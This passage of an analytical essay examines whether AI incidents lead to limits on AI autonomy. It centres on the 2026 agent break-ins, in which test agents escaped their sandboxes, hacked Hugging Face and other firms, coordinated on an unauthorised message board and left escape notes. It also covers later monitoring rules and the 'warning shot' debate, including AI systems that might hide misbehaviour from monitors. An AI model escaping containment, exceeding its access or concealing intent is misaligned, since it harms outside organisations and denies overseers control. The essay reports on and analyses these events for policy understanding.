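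Neither case appears to have led to a law or an order from a regulator. Both led to changes that made mistakes easier to undo, much as Grigorev's did. These changes are good, and backups protect against human mistakes too, but they make an agent's freedom safer without changing how much it has. If separate databases and delayed deletion make errors less harmful, companies may even feel able to give agents more autonomy. A user who opposed such changes as creep would have a weak case unless the agent could also do irreversible harm, such as publishing private data.

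### A school in Minab

The worst harm in these cases also has the least clear cause. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. American forces were using Maven, an AI-based targeting system from the software company Palantir, which helped them hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours.

Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials attributed the strike to old intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Palantir has replied that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, and that he did not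 know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one.

The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the software proposed the school as a target, how old its information was, or how long the person who approved the strike had to check it. Different answers would call for different limits. If an old record listed the building as military, a human planner using it might have made the same mistake, and the remedy would be better intelligence. If reviewers had too little time to notice that the record was out of date, the remedy would be a slower process or fewer targets for each reviewer.

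A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average. Many people must have worked in parallel, so we can't infer from that average how long anyone spent on a single target. But at that pace, a statement that a human decided doesn't settle the question. Elish's concept would apply if the officer who approved the strike had the formal power to refuse but no real opportunity to use it, and not if the officer had time and ignored a warning.

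### What separates the cases

The table sets these incidents side by side, leaving out the AI agent break-ins of summer 2026.

| Incident | Who suffered | Power already available | First official limit | What the limit covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | one pedestrian, who died | state control of road tests | after 8 days | Uber's tests in Arizona |
| Cruise, 2023 | one pedestrian, badly hurt | state permits | after 22 days | Cruise's driverless cars in California |
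| Companion chatbots | teenagers and their families | general consumer law | a year after the first lawsuit | conversations with minors and about suicide |
| Replit and PocketOS | two companies and their customers | none specific to agents | none known | nothing official |
| Grok, 2026 | many women and some children | laws on platforms and sexual images | about two weeks | access to Grok, then sexual image editing |
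| Minab, 2026 | about 120 children | military command | none made public | nothing public |
| Waymo freeways, November 2026 | nobody | state permits | 6 days | Waymo's freeway driving in California |

Incidents seem more likely to lead to limits when the victims are identifiable. Setzer's mother and Raine's parents could testify and sue, and reporters could interview women who had found altered pictures of themselves. People whose records an agent deletes rarely know about it. But identifiable victims can't be the whole explanation, since Waymo's freeway ban followed incidents in which nobody was hurt, and the deaths of 120 children have led to no published limit on targeting software. The children's families are citizens of a country at war with the United States and have few ways to pressure American officials.

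Being clear about whether AI caused the harm seems less important than expected. It is hard to tell whether a chatbot caused a particular suicide, and OpenAI contested the question in court, but legislators acted before any court had decided. They may have thought a duty to respond to suicidal messages was sensible either way. The dispute over cause at Minab is harder to set aside because the facts are secret.

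The speed of the response seems to depend most on whether officials already had the power to act. Limits came within weeks when an official could suspend a permit or apply an existing law, but took a year or more when legislators had to write a new one, even with grieving parents and wide support. Running a coding agent requires no permit, so officials had nothing to suspend when an agent deleted a database. This pattern is consistent with earlier accidents, after which a quick law was much more likely if a proposal was already prepared.

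Limits are probably also more likely when they cause less disruption. Removing a feature that undresses strangers in photos disrupts little, and a taxi company can go back to city streets, but taking work back from a coding agent is disruptive. These cases can't separate the effect of disruption from the effect of permits, because the agents that deleted data needed no permit and would also have been disruptive to limit.

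### Few cases and incomplete records

The seven incidents in the table can't establish which of these features matters. They differ in at least five ways, including the year, the country and the company's behaviour afterwards, so several explanations would fit them equally well. They are also famous, so like famous accidents in other fields, they probably make official limits look more common than they are.

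Databases cover AI incidents more broadly. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit group, collects news reports that people submit, while the OECD's monitor scans the news automatically. When Longoni and colleagues cited the AIAAIC register, it listed more than 370 incidents over three years, 140 of them involving government. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 new incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023.

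None of these counts measures how dangerous AI is becoming. They depend on what journalists report, so they rise when AI is in the news and miss most near misses and any failures that companies keep to themselves. They also mean little without data on how much people used the systems. Federal rules have required companies to report self-driving car crashes since 2021, and anyone can compare these with the miles driven. No such rule covers coding agents. A California law signed in 2025 requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents", but it defines these largely in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a deleted database would not normally count.

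The databases are also designed mainly to record harm, and contain much less information about what anyone did afterwards. A researcher could draw 200 entries at random and check two years later whether each had led to an official limit, a change to a product or nothing. If one incident in twenty led to an official limit, the sample would contain about ten such incidents, twice as many as the famous cases provide, and nobody would have chosen them for being famous.

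## The AI agent break-ins of summer 2026 and what changed afterwards

In July and August 2026, four organisations disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other people's computer systems, or had tried to. Nobody had told the agents to attack these targets. The break-ins are the closest thing so far to a fair test of whether incidents halt the gradual expansion of AI autonomy, because the agents' freedom to act was plainly part of the cause, some of the developers were among the best known in the world, and pollsters had surveyed the public about AI only weeks or months earlier.

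### From one break-in to a series

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an intruder had entered some of its internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole attack to an autonomous AI system, whose activity log contained more than 17,000 events. The intruder accessed some internal data and several credentials used by the company's services, but the company found no tampering with its public models. It had reported the attack to the police but did not yet know whose AI was responsible.

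Five days later, OpenAI announced that the AI was its own. The company had been testing how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software, with some of their usual safeguards removed and no intended access to the internet. The models reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. One of the company's teams had noticed an agent with forbidden internet access in late May, but the security staff uncovered the agents' activity only after an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

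Earlier escapes had drawn much less notice. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recalls one that Anthropic disclosed in April. Anthropic discovered it when a researcher having lunch in a park received an email from the model. An OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside OpenAI.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. It began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It went through 141,006 test runs, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, and found six in which Claude had reached the open internet. In three separate incidents, Claude had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. *AISN #78*, a newsletter from the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, reports that the earliest was in April and that one model had tried to access money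 without permission.

The next disclosure came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests companies' models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents taking sustained action against real people and organisations during a routine test. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some safety filters. Willison (2026) quotes the technical paper, which counts 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts at the test. None of the actions succeeded, and the institute knew of no harm.

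On 5 August Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company. According to Meta, a testing partner had connected the model to the internet by mistake, Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) reports. The partner was Irregular, a security firm that had also worked on Anthropic's tests. Two days later, news broke that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had left a test environment but attacked nobody. That may be weak evidence of its safety, because the answers it was looking for were freely available online, as Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026) noted. Anyone can download Kimi K3 and run it without Moonshot's supervision.

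The largest revision came on 26 August. OpenAI had let three outside researchers spend six days at the company. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, when people had believed there were one or two (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised. A first report of an AI incident can evidently understate its scale by a factor of hundreds, and most of the public reaction comes before the correction.

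### Why some people shrugged

Several people played down the break-ins, for different reasons. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* (2026), written for security professionals, argues that the remedies are old, such as isolating any machine that runs untrusted code and giving each account as little access as possible. On this view, only the attacker's speed and independence were new. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, was far more critical of OpenAI, but she also focused on the security around the model. She told Booth that the test environment had never been properly sealed, and contrasted it with nuclear plants, which often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet.

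Anthropic and Meta also pointed to the test set-up. eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* reports that Irregular went further, saying that no escape or sophisticated attack had occurred in the Meta case. A wrong setting explains how those models reached the internet, but not why they then broke into the systems of companies unrelated to the test. It also fits OpenAI's case badly, since those models got out by finding previously unknown flaws.

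The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that other commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off how powerful the new models were. A developer might gain from such a reputation, but Hugging Face had called the police before it knew that OpenAI was involved, and the British institute has no model to sell. The outside researchers also found a much bigger attack than OpenAI had first described.

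The most common reaction may have been to get used to the news. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* remarks that such escapes had recently seemed alarming but were now "a pretty common story". OpenAI had made its announcement only 17 days before the Kimi story. There were five similar disclosures in that time, each less harmful than the first, and the laboratory work on habituation would predict a rapid loss of interest under conditions close to these.

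### What the polls recorded

Quinnipiac University Poll asked American adults before and after the break-ins whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. In March, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 55% expected more harm. The September 2026 poll of the same title found 53%.

Three other organisations ran surveys shortly before OpenAI's announcement. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) gives the share of people more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up to late June. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares a survey from February and March with one of mostly the same people that ended on 19 July. Gallup asks what Americans consider the country's most important problem, which measures attention more than attitudes.

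| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer | Did OpenAI's announcement fall in between? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44%, April 2025 | 55%, March 2026 | no |
| The same question | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 | yes |
| AI will reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac) | 56%, April 2025 | 70%, March 2026 | no |
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 50%, 2025 | 52%, June 2026 | no |
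| AI will be bad for the country over ten years (Annenberg) | 42%, February–March 2026 | 39%, June–July 2026 | no |
| Oppose new data centres nearby (Annenberg) | 49%, February–March 2026 | 61%, June–July 2026 | no |

The only row that spans the break-ins shows no rise in pessimism. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's was similar, the true change was probably between a seven-point fall and a three-point rise. That range allows a small increase, but not another jump like the previous year's 11 points, which no single accident explains.

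The poll could have missed a real effect in two ways. Alarm might have risen in late July and subsided before the pollsters called, though this seems unlikely because September also brought heavy news about AI risk. The question itself is a more serious problem, because someone could be horrified that agents had broken into a company and still expect AI to do her no harm in daily life.

In the September poll, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. The poll followed a summer in which agents did harm that nobody had ordered, but we can't say whether the break-ins affected these results because we have no earlier answers to either question. The results also don't show that people had become less concerned since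 March, when 80% said they were concerned about AI, because the March question was about AI in general.

Polls on the pace of development are slightly more informative. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports an October AP-NORC survey in which 64% said AI was developing too fast. The Center for AI Safety cites a June survey in which 63% did. The surveys may have differed in wording and method, so the similar results only weakly suggest that opinion didn't change.

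People were becoming more worried about AI during 2026, but mostly about things other than the break-ins. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of employed people concerned that AI could make their jobs obsolete rose from 21% in April 2025 to 30% in March 2026. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports a similar rise in Gallup's polling, of seven points in a year, to 27%. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in about four months, and the whole increase came before OpenAI said anything about the break-ins. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes an October survey by Chapman University in which AI ranked above climate change and cyberterrorism as a fear, but the fears the article mentions are about what AI might do to politics and the economy.

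The largest jump in Pew's series on public attitudes to AI, from 38% to 52%, came between 2022 and 2023, years before the break-ins, so the autumn figures alone could easily exaggerate the break-ins' effect on the public's mood. AAA recorded its largest rise in fear of self-driving cars in the same period. Both rises may have come from a general change of feeling about AI just after chatbots became popular. If so, crashes had less to do with drivers' fear than the AAA figures alone suggest.

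### Attention and voters' priorities

Before the break-ins, hardly any Americans named AI as a leading national problem. Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults between 1 and 19 July to name the most important problem in their own words, and less than half a percent mentioned computers or technology. The figure had been equally low in every earlier month of the year except April, when it reached 1%. Some people worried about AI may have answered "jobs" or "the economy" instead. But Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey of senior congressional staff, also suggests that AI was a low priority for voters. In that survey, 6% expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living.

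The order of voters' concerns had not changed much by the autumn. In early October, YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026) reported that more people than ever put inflation first. At the end of the month, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) listed the economy, healthcare and the Iran war as voters' leading concerns. The break-ins competed for attention with a war and rising prices, much as news of the opioid crisis was displaced by COVID-19 coverage.

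An issue can matter to politicians without reaching the top of such a list. On 7 August, two days after Meta's disclosure, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how Meta isolated its models and who could authorise tests with weaker safeguards (Blunt Rochester, 2026). Either party could also still win support on the issue, since Pew Research Center (2026) found in early July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy.

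Public attention seems to have peaked in September, and the immediate cause was the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. A later issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81* (2026), describes a surge of public attention to AI risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, then put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

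Coxon's resignation seems to have had the high signal value that Kasperson and colleagues expected of such acts of conscience. The public had heard of five escapes in a row, and an insider's departure broke the pattern, much as an odd tone restores attention in Steiner and Barry's experiment. The break-ins may have helped by making Coxon's warning easier to believe, but nobody can measure how much, because we can't observe a September in which a researcher resigned without any earlier break-ins.

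### Bills, the president and an election

American law did not require OpenAI to tell anyone what had happened. Booth reports that California's reporting law and a similar one in New York apply only to incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The New York legislature had passed a stricter version. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, said that it would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, and that lobbying by OpenAI and others weakened it before the governor signed. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI was also challenging California's law in court. No law set security requirements for models that a company uses only internally.

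As with the deleted databases, officials had no permit to suspend, and they could do little at first except ask for information.

In the House of Representatives, members of both parties proposed new powers that summer. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the Frontier Act, which would let the government suspend the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Covering internal use matters because OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. But that attack did limited damage, so it might well not have counted as an imminent catastrophic risk. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make developers ensure that they can slow, suspend or shut down their systems. OpenAI could already do this, and it stopped the tests soon after the alert of 19 July. Its failure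 was that nobody had understood for weeks what the agents were doing, which a duty to monitor would have addressed more directly.

Companies also began to shape the debate. On 28 July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. The letter was about AI that builds its own successors, so it was not a reaction to the Hugging Face incident alone. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. A month later, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates found it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.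 Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

In November, Amodei proposed a stricter plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry writes for its own benefit (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026).

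Trump's own position shifted from denying the danger of AI to accepting that it needed managing, though he accepted little regulation. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

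The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November and will take control in January. AI was a new campaign theme, but *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes candidates talking about lost jobs, electricity bills and children's chatbots. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It still considered strong AI legislation much more likely than before, although Trump would have to sign it. If Congress passes an AI law in 2027, the break-ins will have done little to elect the majority that passes it, but they may still influence what it contains.

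Neither the Frontier Act nor the AI Kill Switch Act appears to have become law by early December, when analysts were still discussing strong federal legislation as a possibility for the new Congress. The clearest new legal limit of the summer was an order signed by New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, that halted large new data centres for a year. Campaigners had held 142 protests against data centres in 42 states on 18 July, three days before the public learned that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Their movement was organised around local grievances and obtained a binding limit, while the attack, though frightening, had no organised victims and had so far led only to proposals.

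Early December is less than five months after OpenAI's announcement, too soon to conclude that no law will follow. The 1938 drug law took longer, even though a bill was already in Congress.

### What the laboratories restricted

OpenAI acted without waiting for a legislature. It quarantined the internal model most responsible for the attack, paused reinforcement learning (a form of training by reward) on the latest models it intended to release, and moved staff to security and safety work. On 26 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while other research was "slowly resuming".

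OpenAI also adopted some rules that could outlast the concern about the break-ins. It now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company eventually wants shutdowns that need no human. Pausing is now the default when staff are in doubt, but OpenAI set this rule itself, and outsiders may not hear of it if the company relaxes the rule under pressure from a rival.

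The pause looks more like a short-lived reaction. By November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it had described in August as forthcoming. OpenAI did not specify in its August account whether Astra depended on the largest run, so the release doesn't show that the run had resumed.

Besides stopping its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic briefly halted some training and tightened security, according to *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an automatically written entry in the OECD's incident monitor. These measures, like OpenAI's, mostly changed how companies train and test models, and they placed few new restrictions on the agents that customers already used.

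The companies had a reason for treating the two separately. The agents in OpenAI's tests ran without the safeguards in its products. When OpenAI repeated the test with ChatGPT's instructions and controls, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer, which checks an agent's actions in place of a person, on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

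This evidence deserves some caution because OpenAI tested its own products and had improved its monitors with knowledge of what the agents had done. A monitor should do well on an attack its designers have just studied, but the next attack may look different. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. METR wants independent investigators to examine the worst cases in depth. It had already recorded 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping tests or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed some matters.

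Hugging Face drew a lesson that points towards fewer restrictions on AI. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, safeguards blocked their requests because they could not distinguish a defender studying malicious code from an attacker writing it. The staff then used a model they could run on their own machines. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model ready, though it says the incident is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. As with mass shootings and gun laws, the same event could support tighter or looser rules.

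### Did businesses give agents less freedom?

Companies kept selling autonomous agents during the weeks of worst publicity. Meta launched a coding agent within a day of confirming its own incident. According to Fortune (2026), businesses pay for such agents because the agents can do tasks unsupervised. On 14 August, 15 days after disclosing its three break-ins, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code.

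Anthropic had probably planned the change well before July, and its experiment with paid testers supported it. Still, an incident involving the company's own models surprisingly did not delay the release, although a delay would have had little downside and a nervous public might have expected one. The break-ins could also have strengthened the case for the change, because OpenAI said an automatic reviewer would have caught the attack.

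Before the British and Meta cases, Lowenstein Sandler told organisations deploying agents that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern", though the risk was no longer hypothetical.

Use of AI at work kept rising gradually, and Census Bureau surveys put the share of American businesses using it at about a quarter, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). These broad figures don't measure how much autonomy businesses give AI. A firm counts as a user whether it has a chatbot draft letters or lets agents run its servers, and it still counts if it withdraws an agent's passwords but keeps the chatbot.

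Private use can also change for reasons unrelated to incidents. In Annenberg's surveys, the share of adults who used AI almost every day fell from 22% in the spring to 16% in June and July, before most people had heard of any break-in. Student holidays may explain part of the drop. If it had come a month later, many observers would have attributed it to the break-ins.

Claude Code's records could provide better evidence. If the break-ins frightened programmers, the share who had set rules to skip approval requests should have grown more slowly from late July. The new default makes later figures hard to interpret, because users in auto mode have less need for such rules, whether or not they are frightened. A reaction to the break-ins would therefore be easiest to see in the 24 days from 21 July to 13 August.

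## The dispute over AI warning shots

Peter Wallich, who used to work at Britain's AI Security Institute, called the attack on Hugging Face "a clear warning shot" the day after OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) quotes him and several others who hoped it would push governments to act. Writers on AI risk had argued for years about whether an incident like this would help. Some expected incidents to convince people when their own arguments had not, and others thought waiting for one was a serious mistake.

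### Four names for one event

*Warning shot*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives the strictest definition of the term. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) collects definitions of several related terms. Some of these definitions mention existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

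| Term | Meaning | Does the Hugging Face attack qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning shot (strict sense) | a global catastrophe that lowers existential risk by making people worry about the next one | no, because the damage was small |
| Warning sign | any event that raises concern about an existential risk | yes, at least among researchers and some politicians |
| Fire alarm | something that makes it common knowledge that people should act, and that acting is socially acceptable | mostly no, because many people dismissed it |
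| Trigger event | a shocking, widely publicised incident that vividly shows the public a serious social problem | partly, because the news spread widely but the polls hardly moved |

Most people in this dispute use "warning shot" for an incident well short of a global catastrophe. According to the EA Forum entry, people also use "warning shot" and "fire alarm" as synonyms for "warning sign". Treating these terms as synonyms hides a difference, because an event can make thousands of people more worried without any of them learning that the others are worried too.

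### Smoke under the door

The idea of a fire alarm for AI comes from *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire as the room filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reacted even when the smoke made them cough, because each student looked to the others for a sign of danger and saw people trying to look calm.

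Yudkowsky thinks that the students held back for fear of looking foolish, and that more evidence would not have helped much. A ringing alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. But everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that many signs of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of mental work, would appear before it arrived, but that none would make people agree it was near. Experts would always find a way to explain each sign away. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. If the people closest to a breakthrough can't see it coming, outsiders are unlikely to agree that it is near.

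The essay is about how close AGI is, so it doesn't apply directly to accidents, which are harder to explain away than research results. Still, many people explained away the Hugging Face attack. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the replies the journalist Casey Newton got when he posted on Bluesky about OpenAI's agents. Some called the attack a marketing stunt. Others said that agents have no intentions, or that these agents had only copied hacker stories from their training data. One journalist's replies are a poor sample of public opinion, but they could make a politician wonder whether showing alarm would look foolish.

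People could also create common knowledge about AI on purpose. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the July letter from AI company employees did this inside the companies. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta signed it, so any employee who favours slowing down now knows that senior colleagues have said so publicly. This common knowledge extended to a few thousand people and came more from the signatures than from visible signs of danger.

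### Why some people count on incidents

The hopeful argument starts from the claim that smaller incidents will come before a catastrophe. AI abilities are uneven, so a system could be excellent at breaking into computers but bad at judging whether it will get caught. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a system with aims of its own might try something risky before a successor with different aims takes its place. If progress is slow or comes in stages, there will be more chances for such failures.

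Governments rarely regulate dangers that have only been forecast, so an incident would let advocates ask legislators to respond to something that has happened instead of a forecast. Wallich told Kahn and Forlini that people had often dismissed misalignment, in which a model chooses actions its user doesn't want, as science fiction. Some security experts had said it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI" to make politicians act. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University doubted that one incident would be enough, but thought that several in a row had made the trend clear.

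The best evidence for this argument may be that the government held back AI products before the break-ins because of what they could do, without waiting for a disaster. The Trump administration had come into office wanting to dismantle AI regulation. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that it alarmed national security officials and bank regulators. In June the president ordered a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities. Later that week the government put temporary export controls on Mythos and on Fable, a public version with more safeguards, after Amazon found a way around the safeguards. Around the same time, OpenAI said that the government had asked it to delay the wide release of GPT-5.6 Sol.

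But these controls look more like a temporary spike than a lasting step up. The government lifted the export controls after two weeks, and the June order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. These measures also addressed hacking ability and did not limit how much agents may do without approval.

The history of other technologies also gives the hopeful side some support. AI Impacts lists the ozone hole, which scientists reported in 1985, two years before governments agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible. In 1972 Americans learned that researchers had left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated for decades, and Congress passed a law on research ethics in 1974. Neither case involved a sudden disaster. However, the list consists of events that campaigners used successfully, so it can't show how often warnings work.

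### Politicians in danger themselves

Some campaigners think that comparisons with past accidents understate how strongly politicians would react to AI. A senator who lets a rail safety bill die is in little danger from the next derailment, but an AI catastrophe could kill everyone, including the senator. Anyone in power who understood this would treat AI like a possible war and might act before anyone died. Governments built nuclear weapons before anyone had seen one explode, because physicists had convinced them of what the weapons could do.

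A commenter on the EA Forum copy of *Warning shots probably wouldn’t change the picture much*, an essay by MIRI's president Nate Soares, says that whether governments act depends partly on personal danger to decision-makers, sudden harm, options that already exist and influential advisers. The commenter's examples include the response to the September 11 attacks, the repair of computers before the year 2000, and the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons.

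This is the strongest version of the hopeful argument, but the nuclear comparison also weakens it. After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, but they couldn't agree on terms and went on to build tens of thousands. Leaders on each side feared the weapons, but feared even more that only the other side would have them. President Trump took a similar position on AI in November, accepting guardrails only if they didn't leave the United States far behind China. A politician who believes AI could kill her still needs a reason to think her own restraint would make her safer.

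### Would governments do better than they did with COVID-19?

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Soares argues that no warning shot would produce a global ban on dangerous AI, because a pandemic that killed millions didn't produce one on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous or more contagious in order to study it. He thinks that ban would have been easier, since only a few researchers wanted to do the work, mostly with public money, whereas huge commercial interests favour AI.

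Yudkowsky's "law of continued failure" is a reason to expect that warning shots will not make careless institutions competent. In his example, a country careless enough to protect every bank account with a nine-digit password will not become competent after thieves steal a hundred million passwords, because a competent country would never have set up such a system.

One problem with the COVID-19 comparison is that nobody has established that the virus came from a laboratory, so the pandemic was a disputed warning about research, even though it was a clear one about pandemics. Commenters on Soares's essay also pointed to harder things that governments had managed, such as slowing the spread of nuclear weapons. But one recalled research by the philosopher Anders Sandberg suggesting that bans are easy when nobody really wants the thing being banned. That condition doesn't hold for AI agents,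 which companies and users want very much.

The policy in Soares's example has also changed since he wrote. In May 2025 Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China, and paused funding for it elsewhere until officials had written a new policy. The order only restricted one country's funding and fell far short of a global ban, but it suggests that 2022 was too early to call the response a complete failure. The order also took five years, which may be too slow for AI.

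### A system that waits

The hopeful argument assumes that dangerous systems will show that they are dangerous. But a misaligned system that understood people well enough would expect them to shut it down after a failed attempt to seize power, so it would behave well until it was confident of success. Warning shots could then come only from the narrow range of systems that are capable enough to do something very frightening but not capable enough to foresee the reaction.

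One reply is that AI systems won't all have the same patient plan, and that some will embezzle money or deceive their owners for small gains and get caught. OpenAI's agents didn't wait, and Newton's column quotes a Reuters report that one had also left notes on how to escape the company's internal constraints.

These cases show that some capable systems misbehave where people can find out. They can't show that other systems aren't hiding misbehaviour, because incident reports cover only the systems that got caught. Suppose that 10 of 100 agents misbehave and monitors catch 9 of them. In the next generation 20 misbehave, but they hide it better and monitors catch only 2. Known incidents would fall from 9 to 2 while misbehaviour doubled. As models improve, a year with few reported incidents will therefore become weaker evidence that they are safe.

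Alexander takes a middle position. He accepts that most people won't believe in a problem until it happens, and he expects early incidents to give humanity a few extra chances. But he thinks a real superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would understand this too and try not to give a suitable warning.

### Reading the event correctly

In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users. A commenter on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern, who concluded from the reaction that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Nothing terrible happened, so people disagreed over whether the threats were alarming or just a minor bug that Microsoft could easily fix.

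The cause of even a deadly incident might not be clear at first. If AI agents at several water companies changed the dose of a chemical and poisoned thousands of people, early reports might attribute the poisonings to a faulty pump in one town and a bad software update in another. By the time investigators found the common cause, many people would have settled on an explanation and lost interest.

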